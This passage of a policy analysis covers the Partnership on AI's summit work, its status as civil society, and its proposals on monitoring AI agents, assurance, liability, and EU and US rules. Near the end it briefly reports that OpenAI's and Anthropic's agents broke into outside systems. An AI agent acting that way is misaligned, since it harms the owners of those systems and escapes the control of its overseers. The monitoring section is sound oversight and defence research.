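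Finally, PAI asked for "tangible implementation mechanisms" to measure what policymakers did about their promises. It returned to this after the New Delhi summit.

### Paris, February 2025

The third summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, moved the series away from safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* takes the "action" in the summit's new name to mean the adoption of AI. PAI used the summit to promote AI assurance, which means the documentation, testing, standards and certification that let outsiders check claims about an AI system.

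Four days before the summit opened, PAI held an evening event in Paris on assurance for open models, where an audit may not hold for copies that other people have altered. The programme, PAI's *Developing an AI Assurance and Accountability Ecosystem* (2025), lists a five-minute welcome by Finlay and the keynote by Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the summit. The first panel, on what an assurance system should contain, had speakers from IBM, the Singaporean government and two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The second, on audits, included speakers from Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Hugging Face. Between the panels, a union official and an OECD director discussed how companies should assess and disclose AI's effects on workers.

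IBM and Hugging Face were the only AI developers on the programme, which was about how outsiders should check foundation models. No other company in the working group behind PAI's guidance on these models had a speaker.

Finlay was also a member of the summit's steering committee under Bouverot, according to PAI's *AI Action Summit*, a first-person post that is evidently hers. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes the committee as "some 30 countries and international institutions" and names no members, so her membership rests on her own account. Her entry in London Futurists' *PAI at Paris*, which says she sits on advisory bodies in France, Canada and the United States, is consistent with that account.

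PAI signed the AI Action Summit's final declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as one of a handful of organisations that were neither governments nor international bodies. Finlay wrote that she joined heads of government in Paris, which suggests that she attended official sessions, but she did not say which. The summit's first day was a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and the heads of state and government met on the second.

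Finlay, who had helped to prepare the summit as a member of its steering committee, judged it favourably. France had widened the subject to include the future of work and AI in the public interest, and she thought this had drawn in thousands of people through events around the city. She praised Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest projects with an initial $400 million. She also welcomed a pledge by companies on the treatment of workers, including people who label data, and said it drew on PAI's guidelines. She noted, without criticising them, that Britain and the United States had not signed the final declaration, and she did not complain about the move away from safety.

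She was more doubtful about the future of the series. She asked how the next summit would build on earlier ones and how the summits fitted with the work of the G7 and the United Nations.

PAI had asked the governments in Paris for four things: public participation, investment in open research, support for workers, and co-operation to make national assurance systems compatible. Finlay called the declaration "high level" but said it addressed most of these topics, which is about right. The declaration endorses open models and multistakeholder dialogue, and promises to study AI's effects on jobs. But it has very little on assurance, the request closest to the subject of PAI's own event. It lists audit among the projects that a new public-interest initiative could support, and does not mention making national systems compatible.

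### New Delhi, February 2026

PAI held a session on 20 February 2026 in the official programme of the fourth summit, the first in the Global South. The session was about monitoring AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. According to PAI's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the underlying question was why testing agents before release is not enough.

Finlay opened the session. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026), she presented two papers on assurance that PAI had begun after Paris. She said any government with an industrial strategy for AI had "better have a comprehensive AI assurance strategy as well". She then welcomed two commitments from the summit, to share data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of AI systems in different languages and uses. PAI had asked frontier companies for usage data in a 2025 report,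 and Finlay said the data-sharing commitment was "exactly this recommendation". The commitment does match PAI's request, but this does not show that PAI brought it about, and Finlay did not say that it had.

Finlay and PAI treated the commitments as part of the Delhi Declaration, which governments had adopted the day before. Srikumar, who moderated the panel, instead called them the "New Delhi Frontier AI commitments". The difference matters for establishing who made the commitments.

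Teo, who had chaired a roundtable alongside Finlay's at Bletchley, gave a keynote. She said that nobody had been talking about agents in 2023, and that governments should now prepare for them instead of reacting after something went wrong. She thought an assurance system needed testing, standards, and independent firms to confirm that a product was safe. Singapore was trying out agents in its public services with Google, partly because she thought a government that had not used them would have little credibility in regulating them.

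Two panellists questioned how well assurance would work across countries. Frederic Werner of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had yet to see a promising AI application from Brussels work equally well in Johannesburg or Shenzhen. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of PAI's board, said that policymakers in each country needed the capacity to monitor AI systems themselves, because otherwise the systems might not reflect the values of the people who lived with them.

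In *Building Momentum*, written the following week, PAI promised to hold regular calls to prepare for Geneva and to track the commitments from every summit in the series. It wrote that people should be able to see what governments and companies had agreed "and exactly where we stand on implementation". Tracking would fill a gap, because the summits have produced several sets of voluntary promises, which are easy to make when nobody checks whether they are kept.

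That July, PAI announced a public tracker, the Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations can report their own actions and results (*Responsible AI Takes Shape*, 2026). It also plans an independent annual report on whether those actions make a difference. PAI did not say that either the hub or the report would track each summit commitment. A company that has broken a promise has little reason to enter it in the hub, so the scheme's value will depend heavily on the annual report.

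PAI announced the tracker at a forum for its Partners in Geneva, alongside a United Nations meeting on AI governance. In its post announcing the tracker, PAI admitted that such gatherings, "including our own", were often too expensive for civil society groups and people from the Global South. This was more specific than Finlay's answer at Bletchley about who was missing.

### Whether PAI counts as civil society

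The British government listed PAI under "Academia and civil society" at Bletchley, and Finlay wrote that PAI was part of the "civil society contingent". The label is reasonable because PAI is a nonprofit that sells no AI products, and civic and nonprofit groups made up most of its membership in 2020. It is also quite unlike the Frontier Model Forum, which the British government listed with the companies. In Paris, PAI signed the declaration alongside the Center for Democracy and Technology and BEUC, the European consumer organisation. In its Seoul statement, it sided with civil society against the Senate roadmap, at least on who had been heard.

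It is equally accurate to call PAI industry-backed, since technology companies founded it, help to pay for it and sit on its board. The full title of Finlay's 2023 podcast episode was "How to make AI safe, according to the tech giants", and London Futurists introduced PAI as a forum where those companies could meet academics, the media and civil society. By that description, PAI includes civil society groups but is not itself a civil society organisation. *Fostering a trustworthy AI* (Kertscher, 2025), a profile of Finlay for McGill University's alumni magazine, likewise describes her as working with organisations from OpenAI to UNICEF.

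The British lists are inconclusive because officials used the categories loosely. At Bletchley they counted Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company, as academia or civil society. They put Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in the same group, then moved it to the companies' group for Seoul.

Counting PAI as civil society matters more because places are scarce. All six companies that founded PAI had their own places at Bletchley, so the label gave another seat to an organisation they support. Finlay used her seat to argue that civil society should have a larger part, which many company representatives would not have done. But she could not have spoken for PAI on a question that divided its members, as facial recognition had. PAI's own word for its approach, "multistakeholder", is more accurate. A government that wants to hear from the companies' opponents still has to invite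 them separately.

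## PAI's positions on agents, assurance and regulation, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 PAI published three reports on AI agents, dated the 11th, 16th and 30th on its *AI Agents* page. They cover ways to catch an agent's mistakes as they happen, the international law that applies to agents, and the questions policymakers still need to research. PAI also held events on agents and assurance alongside that month's UN General Assembly, according to its *Shaping Global AI Governance at the 80th UNGA*.

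PAI treats agents separately from chatbots because agents can act on their mistakes. PAI's *Agents of Change* gives the example of an agent making a bad restaurant booking where a chatbot would only have produced a bad list, and adds that the risks grow significantly in health care or banking.

### Monitoring agents

PAI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* has 13 authors, including one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub. They recommend software that watches what an agent does, flags anything unusual, and then either stops the agent or calls in a person. How much of this an agent needs depends on three things:

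| | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles financial data, affects someone's health, or alters critical code | Schedules meetings or summarises text |
| Reversibility | Moves money, deletes records or sends messages | Works in a test environment |
| Affordances (what the agent's design lets it do) | Chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions | Follows a fixed workflow with predefined tools |

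An agent that pays invoices, for example, takes high-stakes actions that can't be reversed. A check after the transfer is too late, so the monitor has to verify the payee and the amount beforehand. Other mistakes only show up over several steps, so the paper calls for checks before an action, during it and across the whole task.

Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly adjusted monitor will either send people too many alarms or miss the failures that matter. The authors questioned whether the market would pay for monitoring, and asked for more research and for guidance from regulators.

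PAI reported another obstacle a year later in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, by Madhulika Srikumar and Eric Mibuari, which PAI's *Resource Library* dates to 7 October 2026. According to PAI's summary, the software frameworks that people now use for agents do not consistently produce the records that businesses need to monitor them. That is a serious problem for the 2025 advice, because a monitor can't check an action that wasn't logged. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar argued that businesses would end up building the monitoring anyway, and would pay more if they waited for a public failure.

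### Who is responsible when an agent causes harm

PAI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* starts from existing international law. Governments must respect other countries' sovereignty, prevent harm across borders and protect human rights, and PAI says these duties apply when governments use or regulate agents. A government that used an agent to disrupt another country's elections could not use the lack of a treaty mentioning agents as an excuse. An article in Just Security made the same argument and called the existing rules "technology-neutral".

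International law does not bind companies directly, but PAI advises them to follow global standards because this builds trust with users, investors and regulators. It also wants them to call out unlawful behaviour by states, which is difficult for companies that sell to those states. PAI points people who suffer harm to the UN system and other international bodies for redress.

The advantage of this approach is that it needs no new treaty. But it works best for harm done by governments, and many disputes over agents will be between private parties. Suppose a company in one country builds an agent, a business in a second country deploys it, and it deletes the records of a customer in a third. International law may oblige the governments to prevent such harm, but it does not settle which company pays. PAI listed unclear liability among the gaps, along with weak enforcement and conflicting national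 laws.

PAI had not closed the gap by February 2026, when its *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* called for a deeper understanding of liability frameworks and of the need for them. The paper made more definite proposals on related matters. It called for an agreed list of the parties involved in building and running an agent, secure standards for how agents connect to each other, and ways to trace an agent's actions and repair the damage. It also wanted governments to recognise each other's audits and certificates. These measures would all make liability easier to assign, but somebody would still have to write the liability rule. The committee that helped choose the priorities included staff from Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft and rights groups, who would probably disagree about what that rule should be.

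### The case for assurance

In *PAI's Recommendations for the G7 2025 Summit*, PAI said that agents made assurance more important. It set out the full argument in a series of papers between February and May 2026, after introducing the project at its Paris event in 2025. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes the series as a joint effort with PAI. Resaro is a PAI Partner that sells AI testing, so it stands to gain if more organisations pay for assurance.

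Most of the claims that need checking are ordinary ones, such as a vendor's claim that its product is accurate, fair and reliable. The buyer has no independent way of knowing whether the product will perform as promised in the buyer's own conditions. Resaro points out that this also hurts good vendors, who cannot credibly set themselves apart from weak ones. PAI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* says that businesses using AI are also unsure whether their systems comply with the law or with their own policies.

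PAI thinks assurance matters most for complete systems rather than the models inside them. A model that is harmless in a writing tool may be dangerous in a clinic. PAI also thinks assurance has to continue throughout a system's life. However, Jacob Pratt of PAI singled out frontier models as perhaps most in need of outside checks. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, he wrote that risks such as chemical and biological weapons demand evaluation by trusted independent assurers before release.

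PAI wants several groups to provide assurance. Developers would keep their internal teams, outside firms would sell assurance as a service, and researchers in universities and civil society would do it independently. Government AI safety institutes would help assess frontier systems. PAI has not settled which group should check what, and asks policymakers to bring them together to work this out.

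Much of this system is missing. Outside assurers often cannot get access to the systems and documents they need to examine, and few organisations hire them. Assurers told Pratt and other participants at a summit in Glasgow that they did most of their work before deployment, and that monitoring afterwards was the service clients requested least. This is a problem for agents, whose failures may appear only in use. Formal international standards for agents were still at an early planning stage. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) identified gaps in capacity, as well as legal and political hurdles, in poorer countries.

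Buyers also need a reason to trust assurers. PAI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* proposes professional oversight similar to that for accountants or doctors. Policymakers would prioritize a skills framework and professional standards. Professional bodies would vet applicants, keep public registers, investigate complaints, publish the results and expel members where necessary. PAI also suggests that assurers' contracts could let these bodies see client information to review the assurers' work.

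The hardest problem is getting anyone to pay for assurance. PAI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* attributes demand to regulation, liability or market expectations. Insurers might eventually require outside checks before they cover an AI system, but PAI warns that they need better assurance first. Insurance will also mainly cover legal liability, so it can do little about harms for which nobody is liable. Unclear liability for harm caused by agents therefore weakens one of the main reasons to buy assurance.

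PAI was blunter about the companies in comments to the US government. It wrote that there was "insufficient economic incentive for industry to comprehensively assure AI technologies", and that many firms were under immense pressure from shareholders to launch quickly (Partnership on AI, 2025). If that is right, voluntary assurance will not be enough. When PAI polled people at its Glasgow workshop on how to increase demand for assurance, legislation was the most popular answer, chosen by 46% of the 76 respondents. Another 41% chose more transparency, through registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. The group was small and already interested in assurance, and PAI did not adopt legislation as its own preference. Pratt wrote that all the options were worth exploring further.

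### European rules

PAI has come closest to backing a specific set of rules in the EU. The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for all of these companies to document their models. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce risks, report incidents and protect their systems from attack.

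Nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop the code. PAI contributed to all four working groups and sent written comments on several drafts. In *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, published when the Commission approved the code in summer 2025, PAI praised the drafters for listening and said that the final text reflected most of its recommendations. PAI did not list those recommendations individually, so its influence on the code is difficult to judge.

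PAI supported the code but wanted later versions to go further. It asked for more detail on outside evaluations, before and after release, and for "robust safe harbor provisions", which would protect evaluators from legal action over their work. It also wanted clearer guidance on what companies should tell the public, because the code mainly requires them to inform regulators and the businesses that build on their models. PAI called the EU's computing threshold an imprecise measure of risk and asked the Commission to bring it closer to other countries' thresholds. Howell and Ifayemi had raised the same concern in their comparison of eight policy frameworks.

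### American rules

In the United States, PAI has mostly given advice. In 2025 it commented on the federal plan for AI research, which directs funding and does not regulate companies. PAI recommended keeping all nine strategies from the 2023 plan and adding research on agent reliability, open models, assurance and job quality. It also asked for continued support for the National Science Foundation and the US AI Safety Institute. It argued that these steps would strengthen American competitiveness because people are more likely to adopt AI they trust.

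On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which emphasised innovation, infrastructure and exports. PAI neither supported nor opposed the plan as a whole. PAI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for open models, its work on evaluations and its proposals to study AI's effects on workers. PAI thought the plan did too little about hallucinations and about people treating AI systems as if they were human, and left a gap in assuring privately used systems. PAI also warned that other countries might not accept American technology on American terms.

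Meta and IBM had praised parts of the plan, while over 100 civil society groups and academic institutions had signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan". PAI mentioned both responses and endorsed neither. It also listed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" but did not discuss its contents, which is surprising because PAI's criminal justice report had dealt at length with biased data.

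PAI has no known public position on SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Its library lists no publication from between the end of September 2025 and October 2026 about SB 53 or New York's similar RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that supporters saw the California law as a first step towards transparency and lower safety risks, while critics thought it could burden developers unduly. PAI had recommended documentation and safety measures to the same developers, so it had a basis for taking a view.

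PAI also has no known position on whether Congress should override (preempt) state AI laws. In 2026 more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states urged Congress to reject a preemption clause in the proposed Great American AI Act, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. Nicol Turner Lee, now a vice-chair of PAI's board, had opposed an earlier proposal. In remarks collected by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), she said Congress should lead on national standards but that "a blanket preemption would halt oversight on privacy and civil rights". She was speaking for herself, before PAI announced her appointment.

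PAI says it is neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation, which may explain why it tends to comment on how governments should carry out a policy rather than whether they should adopt it. A particular bill could also divide the Partners, as facial recognition had. When Finlay said in New Delhi that governments need an assurance strategy, she likewise did not endorse a bill.

PAI's library up to October also has no title that deals directly with two of the largest controversies of 2026, though PAI or Finlay may have commented on them elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, and leaders of both companies proposed ways to slow or limit frontier development. The October report on missing records is relevant to the break-ins, since investigators need to know what an agent did. Pratt's call for independent evaluation before release comes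 closest to addressing the pace of development. Such evaluation could delay a product, but it would not stop a company from training a more powerful model.

### The Global AI Progress Hub and its annual report

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss international co-operation and share what has worked. Finlay co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI at its first meeting, in July 2026. PAI announced the Global AI Progress Hub and the annual report, "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress", at the same meeting.

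"The responsible AI field does not lack principles," Finlay said in the announcement by Partnership on AI (2026). "What it lacks is proof." The hub is meant to collect this evidence from organisations, all reporting within a common framework. It will also begin to track actions that come out of international summits. The annual report will then assess the entries, using a method developed with guidance from people in several sectors.

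The hub will not open to the public until spring 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge the quality of the entries. PAI did not say in its announcement who would verify them, or how the report would treat an organisation that submitted nothing. Verification matters because Finlay promised a "verified, shared baseline" and the organisations are describing their own work.

PAI calls the report independent, but it will measure the progress of PAI's own Partners, who are also helping to pay for the project. Early entries came from Partners and their affiliates, including the think tank New America and BBC StoryWorks, a commercial arm of the BBC. PAI as a whole received 53% of its 2025 revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). With money from many sources, PAI may well be independent of any single company, but it is harder to call it independent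 of its Partners as a group.

PAI's closest answer is the SAIGE Council, a standing group of outside researchers and experts that it set up in 2025. The council's job is to make sure that PAI's work meets "the highest standards of independence and rigor", according to the web edition of the annual report. That could help, but PAI did not mention the council when it announced the hub, or say whether the council could overrule PAI's staff on a finding about a funder.

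PAI advises assurers to publish their ethical standards, accept complaints and submit to outside discipline. It could also apply similar principles to the annual report by naming the project's funders and the amounts they gave, letting outsiders challenge an entry, and assessing important companies whether or not they took part. PAI gained some experience with such assessments in its 2026 review of 13 model developers.

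### The board and Finlay's position in 2026

Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC, became chair of PAI's board in 2026. He succeeded Jerremy Holland of Apple, who became chair emeritus after his term ended. PAI announced Turner Lee, who founded the AI Equity Lab, and Premkumar Natarajan, chief scientist at the bank Capital One, as the new vice-chairs. None of the three works for a leading AI developer. However, a BBC executive now chairs the board while another part of the BBC contributes to the hub, which is a further reason to have someone else check the entries.

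Large developers are still represented on PAI's board. PAI had earlier appointed Helen King of Google DeepMind and Roslyn Docktor of IBM, along with Christina Colclough, an advocate for workers. Docktor joined as Francesca Rossi, another IBM executive, left after serving since PAI's early days.

PAI had nearly 130 Partners in 15 countries in mid-2025 and more than 150 Partners by July 2026. Its announcement of 6 July 2026 names Finlay as chief executive. No later report of a successor has come to light, nor has any statement confirming that she still held the post in December.
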